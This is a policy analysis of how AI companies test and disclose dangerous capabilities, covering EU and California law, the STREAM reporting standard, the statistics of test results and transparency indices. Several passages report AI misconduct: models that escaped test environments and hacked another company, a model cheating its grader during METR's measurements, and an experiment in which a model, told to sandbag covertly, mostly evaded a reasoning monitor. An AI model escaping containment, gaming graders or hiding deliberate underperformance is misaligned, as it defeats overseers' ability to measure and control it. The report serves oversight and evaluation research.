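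The Commission took a firmer tone in September, after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had attacked another company during testing. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman, said that the AI Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, thought this was the first time the Commission had publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

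By early November, the AI Office was still analysing the first replies. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had just sent both companies further questions about models that escaped their test environments. She mentioned formal investigations only as a possibility. The companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Even a strict reporting duty can't reveal incidents that a company hasn't noticed, and Virkkunen said companies don't always know what their agents are doing.

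### The four claims under each law

The table shows how far each law covers the four claims a company makes when it publishes test results and releases a model. It leaves out measures that deal mainly with outside checks, such as Illinois SB 315 and the California bills SB 813 and AB 1405.

| Law | The company ran the tests | It reported accurately and completely | The tests could have found the danger | The results justify the decision |
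|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Yes, for tests its own framework promises | Mostly accuracy; summaries are enough | No, unless the framework promises it | No |
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | Yes | Partly | Partly, through the duty of reasonable care | Yes, through the ban on unreasonable risk |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | As in California | As in California, with room for further reporting rules | No, unless the framework promises it | No |
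| AI Act with the Code (EU) | Yes | Yes to the AI Office; a summary at most to the public | Yes | Yes, by criteria the company sets and must defend |

A "yes" means that the company has a legal duty, or has signed the Code and so accepted one way of meeting a legal duty. It doesn't mean that anyone has checked whether the company complies. Even under a strict rule, a regulator would not discover the 20 questions if it never opened Birch's report.

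### The argument for reporting duties alone

Supporters of laws like SB 53 can argue that lawmakers don't yet know enough to choose a test, so they should require only disclosure for now. Researchers still disagree about how to measure whether a model would help someone build a weapon, and OpenAI admits that it lacks a definitive test for autonomy. Companies that sign the EU's Code accept that finding the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge".

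But lawmakers can rule out a very bad test without knowing which test is best. Researchers who disagree about laboratory trials could probably agree that 20 multiple-choice questions are inadequate. Even a low minimum standard that everyone could accept might make a difference. A supporter of reporting alone might object that the large developers already do much more than Birch. Some do, but the Future of Life Institute found reports of dangerous capability tests for only five of the nine leading models it assessed.

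Fixed standards might also lock in poor tests. If a law had required a particular set of biology questions in 2023, companies might still be using them after all new models could answer nearly every question. They would have satisfied the law and might have spent less on better tests.

The EU tries to avoid this by setting a general standard and leaving the choice of test to the company. Under the Code, "state of the art" means the forefront of research and practice, so the requirement becomes stricter as methods improve. Companies may also use alternatives to the listed methods if they can show equal or better results. The experts who led the drafting recommended regular reviews, perhaps every two years.

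This answers the worry about lock-in but makes the standard harder to apply. Two competent people could easily disagree about whether a test is at the forefront of research, so an auditor might not accept "state of the art" as a suitable criterion, and a company's lawyers would have more room to dispute what it requires. A rule requiring 200 questions would be easy to check but would soon be out of date.

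Supporters also expect disclosure to produce the evidence needed to write better standards. The California legislature wrote in SB 53 that a "robust and transparent evidence environment" can align companies' incentives with consumer protection and good safety practice. If companies publish their testing methods, researchers can compare the methods, and lawmakers can later require the ones that work.

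This depends on what the reports contain. SB 53 requires only summaries, and a hundred summaries like Birch's would show how models perform on short quizzes, but not what a more demanding test would have found. A stronger duty could help by requiring companies to publish the number of attempts, how they treated refusals and some sample answers. California could adopt such a duty without deciding which tests are adequate, so the argument from evidence supports much fuller reporting than SB 53 requires.

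### The argument for adequacy duties

One argument for requiring companies to test adequately, and not only to report their tests, is that an honest report of a weak test gives little assurance. Suppose, hypothetically, that one in five new models is dangerous and that a test never flags a safe model. If the test misses 60% of dangerous models, a model that passes still has a 13% chance of being dangerous (0.12/0.92). If the test misses only 5%, the chance falls to about 1% (0.01/0.81). The company could truthfully report "no danger found" in both cases.

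Someone who understood the test could take this into account and give Birch's result almost no weight. That is a fair defense of a reporting duty, provided the report describes the test well. But the public would learn only that the danger remains unknown. Only Birch, and anyone it gives access to, can run a better test before the release.

A reporting duty on its own may also reward weak testing. Better tests cost more and are more likely to reveal a danger that forces the company to delay a release or pay for safeguards. If Birch asked 200 hard questions and reported an alarming score, it would look worse than a competitor that asked 20 easy ones.

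Companies also have reasons to test carefully, since a disaster would bring lawsuits and embarrassment. Some do publish unwelcome results. OpenAI, for example, announced that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached its "high" category. But OpenAI also decided what that finding required, and under its reading of the framework it did not need to add safeguards. Reputation probably gives a well-known company more reason to test carefully than it gives a company like Birch, whose reports few people read.

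Publication may also come too late for outsiders to object before release, because SB 53 lets a company publish its report on the day it releases the model. If a critic later finds that a test was poor, a company that still controls the model can add safeguards or withdraw it. But if the company has released the weights, anyone may already have a copy.

The argument's weakest assumption is that a regulator can tell a good test from a bad one. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200. They warned that the Commission's hiring rules made it hard to compete for technical talent. An understaffed regulator might approve a long, well-written report on a poor test. In her account of the first three months of enforcement, Virkkunen mentioned questions and replies but gave no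 verdict on any company's testing.

A modest adequacy duty would demand less of a regulator. Its staff could check that a company asked enough questions, allowed several attempts and didn't count refusals as wrong answers, even if they didn't know the best way to test for biological weapons risk. A company could meet this minimum and still miss dangers, but Birch's current test would not meet it. The objections to fixed standards seem much stronger against a detailed list of required tests than against such a minimum.

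### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

In August 2026, OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, asked California to extend the law beyond reporting. It wanted the law to require companies to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems, and to strengthen cybersecurity requirements throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). A month earlier, two of OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

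California's SB 53 counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A company might therefore argue that the law does not require it to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt. The EU's Code, by contrast, requires a company to report its model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

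OpenAI's proposal would set a standard for how companies supervise and protect a model while they develop it. This would strengthen a law that mostly requires documents, but it wouldn't improve the evaluations. Birch would have to supervise its model during the biology test, but the test could still have only 20 questions.

Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells systems for controlling AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies like OpenAI. He thought the protections might be necessary even so. OpenAI made a similar point about costs in 2025, when it warned Newsom that early-stage teams, unlike large firms, often could not absorb them. SB 53's main duties currently apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so small developers would face the new costs only if California also lowered that limit or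 wrote the new duties to cover them.

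## What a published evaluation report lets an outsider check

SB 53 requires only a summary of a company's tests, but several companies publish much longer system cards. Even if every score in a system card is accurate, concluding that the model is safe enough to release takes several more steps of reasoning. An outsider can check those steps only if the company publishes the details behind them.

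### From a low score to a safe model

Alder, the invented company from the first section, must install a filter if its model scores 60 or more on 100 biology questions. Say the model scores 45. To conclude that it can do without the filter, Alder needs five things to be true:

1. The test represents the threat, so a model that does badly on it would be little help to someone making a weapon.
2. Alder's elicitation was strong enough to bring out the model's full ability.
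3. The sample of questions and attempts was large enough for 45 to be close to the model's true score.
4. Alder fixed the threshold of 60 before it saw any results.
5. The result really is below 60, and would stay there under any reasonable way of scoring the answers.

If each of these five had an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 59% (0.9⁵). If one were false, the model might still be safe, but Alder would no longer have good grounds for saying so.

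It takes much less evidence to show that a model is dangerous than to show that it is safe. If a model breaks into a well-protected computer system during a test, nobody needs to ask whether the testers tried hard enough, because more effort could only have revealed more capability. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

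The first assumption is getting harder to defend in biology. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed eight AI companies' tests. The most common were public question sets, and models had quickly reached the top of the scale on all of them. Even the sets designed to capture practical laboratory skill leave out many complications of real work, so it's unclear what a very high score means. SecureBio, which writes such tests, reported that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 beat all its expert human scores on question-and-answer tests. A company whose model does that well has to either argue that the test doesn't represent the threat or treat the model as dangerous.

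### What a report has to include

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting these tests after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups and covers only benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) on chemical and biological risks. Most of the criteria relate to one of Alder's five assumptions.

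| Assumption | What the company should publish |
|---|---|
| The test represents the threat | The type of attacker and the ability that the test concerns; a sample question and answer |
| Elicitation was strong | The model version, the safeguards switched on, the prompts and tools, the sampling method, and limits on computing time |
| The sample was large enough | The number of questions and of runs; a confidence interval or similar measure |
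| The company fixed the threshold beforehand | The results that would have changed its conclusion, and whether it registered them in advance |
| The result fell below the threshold | The scoring method, how far graders agreed, and how human experts scored |

A company can meet each criterion partly or fully. On elicitation, it gets partial credit for listing its methods, and full credit only if it describes them in detail, including how it designed the prompts and how much computing time it allowed. The detail matters because "custom fine-tuning" could mean a week of careful work or an afternoon's. For hacking tests, a useful description would name the model's tools. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records one system card that listed a terminal, a code editor and standard tools for testing a network's defences.

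STREAM also covers how the company made its decision. McCaslin and colleagues want companies to state how long their safety staff had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone notably disagreed about how to interpret them. They also ask for a prediction of how much better the model might perform in three to six months, as users find better ways to use it.

The standard measures the quality of the reporting, not the tests. Birch, the invented company whose test is 20 multiple-choice biology questions, could meet nearly every criterion by describing that test carefully. McCaslin and colleagues accept this, as long as the report gives outside reviewers enough information to discover that the test is poor. But a journalist or a customer might notice only Birch's high STREAM score.

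### What 20 failures prove

Suppose a company asks its model to carry out a cyberattack 20 times, and it fails every time. Its true success rate could still be well above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. The highest rate compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance exactly 5%:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

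The true success rate could therefore be as high as 13.9%. At that rate, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.139)¹⁰, or about 78%, of succeeding at least once. A report of "no successes in 20 attempts" thus can't rule out a model that would probably succeed for anyone willing to try ten times.

More attempts shrink the uncertainty, though slowly:

| Attempts, all failures | Highest true success rate at 95% confidence | Chance of at least one success in ten tries at that rate |
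|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 78% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 39% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 26% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3% |

The company would need nearly 600 failures in a row to bring the last column below 5%.

These figures are upper limits, and the model's true success rate may well be zero. They also depend on the attempts being independent. Ten more tries won't help a model that fails because it lacks essential knowledge, while an attacker who can learn from each failure may have a higher chance of success over ten tries than calculated. If the company tried 20 different tasks once each, the 13.9% limit applies to the average success rate for tasks of that kind, so the model could do much better on one of them.

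The value of repeated attempts also depends on whether the attacker can recognise a success. In a cyberattack this is usually easy, because the attacker gets in. Someone with ten laboratory protocols, only one of which works, might need months to find out which. The 78% figure is therefore more worrying for hacking than for biology.

For a test with many questions, the usual margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. A model that gets half of 33 questions right has a margin of 17 percentage points either way. The same score on 300 questions has a margin of under 6 points. A reader can easily calculate this, but only if the company has published the number of questions.

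### Company reports in 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed at the time. All three researchers had helped write STREAM. For most tests, two of them scored the report separately before the group settled disagreements, and they invited the companies to object.

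No company did very well. For one of o3's tests, OpenAI met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria at least partly, but for another it met only 8 of 22. The best-documented test in Anthropic's report met 11 of 23, and the best in Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. The companies wrote these reports before STREAM came out, so they couldn't have followed it. But for 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one company met at least part of the requirement, so each could have improved a lot by copying the others.

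None of the three reports met the other seven criteria. None included a sample question, a full description of elicitation, or a concrete account of what results would have changed the company's conclusion. So an outsider couldn't properly check whether the tests represented the threat, whether the elicitation was strong, or whether the company had decided in advance what would count as dangerous. Anthropic, for instance, used a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge. Without a sample question, readers couldn't tell whether the model had to plan a difficult procedure or just recall facts.

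Reed and colleagues also give two examples of how a missing detail can mislead readers. OpenAI gave o3 a virology test by SecureBio in which the model had to pick one correct answer. o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59%, so o3 seemed no better. On a harder version, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. SecureBio recommends the harder version, but it published that recommendation only after the o3 report came out, and OpenAI had stated which version it used. In the second example, Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and roughly the same on the others.

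Stein-Perlman, who ran the AI Lab Watch scorecard, was more critical when he reviewed the same generation of reports in June 2025, mainly because companies didn't explain their conclusions. OpenAI wrote that its models were on the cusp of being able to help novices create known biological threats. But o3 had matched or beaten experts on three of its four biology tests and was close to the ceiling on the fourth, and OpenAI didn't explain why these results put the model below the danger threshold. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for bioweapons without explaining which tests were decisive.

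He found similar gaps in the reports on hacking. OpenAI's Deep Research system solved 70% of a set of professional-level challenges. OpenAI judged that its models didn't solve enough of these challenges to be dangerous, but it didn't say how many would be enough. For a group of three tests on simulated networks, Anthropic reported only that Claude Opus 4 had generally done better than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of them.

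Stein-Perlman also thought that companies were underestimating their models' capabilities through poor elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported scores of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had earlier reported 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. That is 0.30 higher than Anthropic's score for the same model, ten times the difference Anthropic found between the two models. Anthropic cautioned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, so elicitation may not account for all of the difference. But a reader who saw only Anthropic's figures would have had no reason to suspect that Sonnet 3.6 could score more than twice as high.

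Google DeepMind reported an even larger change when it rescored one of its own tests. It first reported a score of about 0.15 on AI research tasks, with one attempt at each, but the score rose to about 0.72 when it later allowed the model several attempts. Repeated attempts alone could explain a jump that large, since a model that solves a task 15% of the time has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in eight independent tries (1 − 0.85⁸).

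Stein-Perlman described his examples of poor elicitation as cherry-picked, because companies published too little for a systematic review. Reuel and colleagues have since provided broader evidence, although most of the benchmarks they cover are unrelated to severe risks. They found that 96.5% of reported results lacked at least one basic detail that another tester would need to repeat the test, such as the prompt template. Where a developer and an outside group had both reported a result, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these details and the developers supplied none. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than a 5% margin about half the time.

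### GPT-6 Astra's system card

Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed over time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, supports that impression, at least for OpenAI's biology tests. OpenAI uses four tests to decide whether a model could help novices create known biological threats, which is its "High" level. These are the results for three of them:

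| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Open-ended questions on laboratory protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |

OpenAI now uses the harder version of SecureBio's virology test and explains where the thresholds come from. The virology threshold is the score of an expert at about the 80th percentile of a group of 36 virologists, who averaged 22.1%.

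The last column deals with the mistake Alder's staff made in the first section when they marked refusals as wrong answers. Astra declined to fully answer so many of the tacit knowledge questions that its score depends mostly on how OpenAI treats refusals. Astra scores 63.3% if they are marked wrong, well below the 80% threshold, and 90.0% if they are marked correct, well above it. The difference is equivalent to 16 of the 60 questions.

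OpenAI calls the higher score a conservative upper bound, since the model would probably have got some of those questions wrong. Testing a version trained not to refuse would be more direct, but that training can weaken a model. McCaslin and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI model did better on two tests with its safeguards than without them, and recommend testing both versions.

Because OpenAI published the number of questions, readers can also estimate the margin of error. Astra's adjusted score on the protocol questions was 45.4%, with a margin of about 9 points if the 108 questions are treated as a random sample and the model answered each once. That gives a range from 36% to just under 55%, which includes the 54% threshold. The threshold is also uncertain, because it is the 80th percentile of only 19 scientists, which is roughly the score of the fourth best. Astra's performance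 is probably below the threshold, but the gap between the two percentages makes this look more certain than it is.

In this case the answer made no difference to OpenAI's decision. Astra exceeded the thresholds on three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. If the rule had required a model to exceed all four, the same scores would have put Astra below High. This is why STREAM asks companies to give a threshold for each test and also explain what combination of results would change their conclusion.

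OpenAI's descriptions of the virology and protocol tests also don't include a sample question, the prompts, or the number of times Astra attempted each question. In its introduction to the capability tests, OpenAI says only that it tried "a variety of elicitation methods", including different prompts and supporting software where relevant, and that the results are a lower bound on what the model could do. A lower bound above the threshold is enough to show that the model has crossed it, but when the result is below the threshold, an outsider can't tell how much higher the model could score with better elicitation.

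OpenAI states the first assumption as a hypothesis, that learning hands-on laboratory work is one of the main obstacles for a novice. It writes that further laboratory studies might change its conclusion. Because the hypothesis is stated, a reader can disagree with it.

When OpenAI treats a model as High, its argument that the model is safe depends on safeguards rather than on limits to the model's abilities. In July 2025, the system card for *ChatGPT agent* reported that OpenAI had applied its High safeguards without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. This was sensible, because tests couldn't rule the danger out. But outsiders then need to know whether the safeguards work, and there is no agreed way to judge that, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a GovAI technical report.

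OpenAI still relies on low scores to show that Astra is below "Critical", the next level up. A model at that level could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI retired two of its three older tests for this level and added three that it considers more relevant. Astra stayed below the Critical threshold on all four current tests, so OpenAI concluded that High safeguards were enough. Replacing weak tests is good practice, but when a company changes its tests and clears its model in the same report, readers have more reason to ask when it set the new thresholds.

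The card also has a dated list of corrections. On 22 September, for example, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health questions, because it had set up the earlier test wrongly. OpenAI deserves credit for admitting the error publicly, but readers could not have spotted it from the original figures, since a wrong setting produces a percentage that looks like any other.

Not every company has improved as much. Google DeepMind left most of the description of its elicitation methods for Gemini 3.1 Pro to an older report, so it would lose credit under STREAM, which counts only what is in the report itself. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), weaknesses in testing, including elicitation that may not bring out a system's full capabilities, make it hard to compare models or track their progress over time.

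### When the model cheats

A scoring rule can matter even more than it did for Astra's refusals. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which Sol cheated. The highest estimate is more than 23 times the lowest.

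A model might cheat on a task, for example by exploiting a flaw in the program that marks its work to pass without doing the task. The tester can count such an attempt as a failure, leave it out, or count it as a success. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long task. It succeeds without cheating in four, fails in three and cheats in three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% (4/7) if the tester leaves those attempts out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. If the tester is looking for the longest task that the model completes half the time, this task is too long under the first rule but not under the other two.

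How to score a run in which the model cheated depends on the question being asked. If the question is whether a model can do a month of engineering work honestly, tricking the grader shouldn't count as success. But counting every cheat as a failure may underestimate the model, because it might have been able to do the work properly had it tried. If the question is whether a model could get around security controls, finding an unplanned way through is arguably the ability the test should detect.

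In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) concluded that Sol was below the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. A reader would probably find that judgement easier to accept after seeing a time horizon of 11.3 hours than one of more than 270 hours. METR's three figures at least show how much the result depends on the rule. A company that published only one of them could be accurate and still leave a very misleading impression.

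### Models that recognise a test

Everything so far depends on the model trying to do well, or at least behaving in a test as it would elsewhere. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or it might deliberately do worse on questions about dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI lists test awareness as one limitation of its work on Astra's behaviour, and warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

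OpenAI also tested whether it would notice if Astra sandbagged. It instructed the model to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A second AI system then read Astra's written reasoning for signs that it was underperforming on purpose. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, this monitor caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong. For the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, the monitor caught nearly all such questions.

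Astra did this on instruction, so the experiment doesn't show that it sandbags unprompted. When OpenAI only mentioned that it was monitoring the model's reasoning, OpenAI saw no attempt to hide the sandbagging. But OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch the model if it tried to sandbag covertly. An outsider with only the published scores is even less able to catch it, and a fuller description of the prompts wouldn't help much.

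### Why companies leave details out

Companies may keep details of their evaluations secret because publishing them could help attackers or competitors. An attacker could use a test question that names a pathogen and the steps for modifying it, or a description of how testers got past the model's refusals. Methods that bring out a model's best performance in a safety test may also be commercially valuable. Reed and colleagues suggest both reasons as possible explanations for the gaps they found, and Epoch AI also thinks companies may be trying to limit hazardous information. Another concern is that published questions may end up in the training data of later models, which could then answer from memory.

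All three have fairly good remedies. A company can publish a sample question with the pathogen and the key steps blacked out, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study, and readers can still see how hard the question is. Publishing one question is also much less likely to contaminate future training data than publishing the whole set. If elicitation methods are too sensitive to print, Reed and colleagues recommend showing them to an independent third party, which can publicly confirm that the testers followed good practice. Under STREAM, a company that does this loses no credit for the omission.

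*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes three levels of disclosure to outside evaluators. At the lowest level, the company only makes statements about its internal tests, such as whether any results conflicted, perhaps as yes-or-no answers. At the next, it describes its methods and gives sample sizes and confidence intervals. At the highest, it shares its full internal reports and transcripts of attempts to misuse the model. The company can redact sensitive passages that aren't central to the results, or restrict the riskiest reports to a few readers.

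These arrangements protect secrets, but the public has to trust someone else's reading of them. A statement that "an expert reviewed our elicitation" gives little assurance if the expert had two days, or saw only what the company selected. Such a review is still better than the company's word alone, and it may be the best available option for material that really is dangerous.

Companies may have another reason to avoid saying in advance which results would change their minds. They often weigh many kinds of evidence together, and a fixed rule could force a bad decision if a test turned out to be flawed. Reed and colleagues accept this, but suggest that a company publish an indicative set of results that would signal higher risk, which it could later revise with an explanation. This seems a fair compromise, because the company keeps its discretion and readers can see when it has changed its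 criteria.

These reasons don't explain some of the most common gaps. It's hard to see how knowing that a company ran a test five times would help an attacker, or how a confidence interval would help a competitor. Google DeepMind left human experts' scores out of its virology results even though SecureBio had already published them. McCaslin and colleagues wrote example answers for their own criteria and found that a company could satisfy many of the criteria in a few sentences.

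## Whether disclosure has changed what AI companies do

A company could add those few sentences to its system card without changing its tests, but people who favour disclosure expect companies to test more carefully once outsiders can read about the tests. Outside pressure has persuaded AI companies to publish more, at least for a while, but there is very little evidence on whether it has improved their testing.

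### The argument for disclosure

The argument has four premises:

1. Companies report their tests truthfully.
2. Readers can work out what the reports show.
3. Readers react in ways that cost a company something when its tests are poor.
4. The company responds by improving its tests, and not only its documents.

Alder is the invented company whose staff asked each biology question once and counted refusals as wrong answers. If Alder describes this method honestly, a researcher may notice that it is weak and write about it. A large customer may then put off signing a contract. Alder's managers could win the customer back by repeating the test properly, but they could instead hire a better writer or leave the method out of the next report.

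The third premise is easier to satisfy for ordinary products than for severe AI risks. Someone who buys a car with bad brakes is likely to be in danger themselves. A firm that buys a coding assistant is in no more danger than anyone else if the same model helps a stranger start an epidemic, so it has little reason to pay extra for good biological testing. Most of the pressure would have to come from regulators, journalists, investors or the AI company's own staff.

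### Why silence can look like bad news

Supporters of disclosure can borrow an argument from economics. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, companies will reveal even unflattering facts when no law requires it, a result economists call unravelling.

Suppose five companies have tests that would catch 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of dangerous models. Each company knows its own figure, can prove it at no cost, and wants to look good to readers. Readers know the five figures but not which figure belongs to which company.

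| Companies still silent | What readers expect of a silent company | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 70%, 50%, 30%, 10% | 50% | The companies at 90% and 70% |
| 50%, 30%, 10% | 30% | The company at 50% |
| 30%, 10% | 20% | The company at 30% |
| 10% | 10% | Nobody, because readers have already guessed |

Sensible readers can treat any company that publishes nothing as the worst. This gives every company except the worst a reason to publish. It also gives them a reason to improve their tests, because readers will see the improvement.

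The result depends heavily on whether readers can check the figures. If they can't, the company at 10% can claim 90%, and so can all the others. Readers then learn nothing from the claims and expect 50% from every company. The company with the best tests gains nothing by publishing and loses part of its reason for having good tests. A ban on false statements, such as California's, helps with claims about which tests a company ran, but much less with claims that those tests would catch most dangers, because these are so hard to disprove.

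Unravelling can also stop halfway if publishing has a drawback, such as giving away trade secrets. If each company minds this as much as a 25-point fall in readers' opinion, the company at 90% still publishes, because it gains 40 points. Readers then expect 40% of the other four, so the company at 70% would gain 30 points and publishes too. The remaining three companies average 30%. The company at 50% would gain only 20 points, so it keeps quiet, and readers can't tell it from the company at 10%.

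A company may also fail to disclose something because it doesn't know the answer. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) report in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that some AI companies lacked the information the researchers wanted and would have found it expensive to produce. A company that expects an embarrassing result can skip the test and truthfully say it has no result to publish.

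### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best record of what AI companies disclose is a scorecard led by Stanford researchers. They began it with *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) to encourage developers of foundation models (large models that many products are built on) to share more about how they build and release these models.

Each edition has 100 yes-or-no indicators, worth a point each. They cover the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, the model itself, and its distribution and use. Two researchers score every indicator separately and then settle their differences. Their separate scores matched on about 85% of indicators in 2023 and 2024 and 89% in 2025. Companies can then contest the scores they receive.

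*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies' transparency scores rose and then fell sharply, but the scoring method changed each time.

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest and lowest | 54 and 12 | 85 and 33 | 95 and 14 |
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who gathered the information | The researchers | The companies | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six |
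| Indicators | The original 100 | The same 100 | 55 new, 36 revised, 9 unchanged |

In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues stopped searching the web for information and asked companies to submit reports instead. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Without these disclosures, the average score would have been about 44, which is 14.2 points lower. AI21 Labs published the first model card for its model during the process. Some companies told the researchers that they took part because customers asked them to.

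This is fairly strong evidence that asking companies specific questions and publicly scoring their answers gets them to disclose more. But some of the new information was easy to give. The largest share of the new information was about the people who label training data, mainly because several companies clarified that they didn't use such workers. OpenAI's only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn an inaccurate tool for detecting AI-written text.

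The drop from 58 to 41 overstates the later decline in disclosure, because the researchers had made many indicators stricter and added companies such as xAI and Alibaba. They also wrote the reports for companies that wouldn't, and those companies scored about half as much as the rest. Wan and colleagues suggest this could be because a company can reveal facts no outsider could find, or because companies unwilling to write a report may be more secretive in general.

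Six companies appear in all three editions, which removes one source of confusion:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Average | 36 | 54 | 43 |

All six companies' scores fell after 2024, but together they still scored higher than in 2023, even though the questions were harder. Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places to the bottom two. One passage in the 2025 edition gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but this report uses the figures that fit that edition's overall average.

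Some of the decline is real, because a few companies withdrew answers to questions that hadn't changed. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power, then stopped naming a provider. The number of companies willing to submit a report also fell from 14 to seven, and Microsoft, which had submitted one in 2024, declined.

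If readers punished silence as the unravelling argument predicts, companies would find it much harder to withhold information. The companies' reasons fit the version of the argument in which publishing harms the company that does it. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 indicators with a standard sentence about protecting proprietary information. Google said it withheld its computing figures because competitors might learn about its methods from them. Publishing probably does cause such harm, although IBM scored 95. IBM estimated that its model cost $10 million to build, so it may have had fewer secrets worth protecting than the companies with the most capable models.

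Customers seem to influence AI companies when the customers bear the risk themselves. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues note that a business that builds a product on another company's model takes on some of that model's risks. IBM advertises that its models avoid problems such as pirated training data, which could cause legal trouble for a customer. Customers face much less direct risk when a company poorly tests whether its model could help someone make biological weapons.

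Companies' choices about which test results to publish also follow their incentives. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of their models' capabilities, which help to sell the models. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated risks before release and published the results by the time the model came out. Wan and colleagues suggest that publishing risk results could expose a company to lawsuits. Only IBM gave enough detail for outsiders to repeat its risk evaluation, so readers had to take much of the other three companies' work on trust.

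Even a large rise in these scores wouldn't show that companies are testing better. Only five of the 100 indicators in 2025 are in the group on risks, and all five measure what the company disclosed. During the 2025 scoring, companies gained almost ten points on average by correcting, clarifying or updating their answers, which they could do without running any new tests.

### The AI Safety Index over time

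The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers conduct as well as disclosure, so it should come closer to detecting better testing than a measure of disclosure alone would. Eight companies appear in both *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and the Summer 2026 edition, and only Meta's overall score rose. The average for the eight fell from 1.56 to 1.39, on a scale where 2.0 is a C.

| Company | Risk Assessment | Safety Frameworks | Information Sharing |
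|---|---|---|---|
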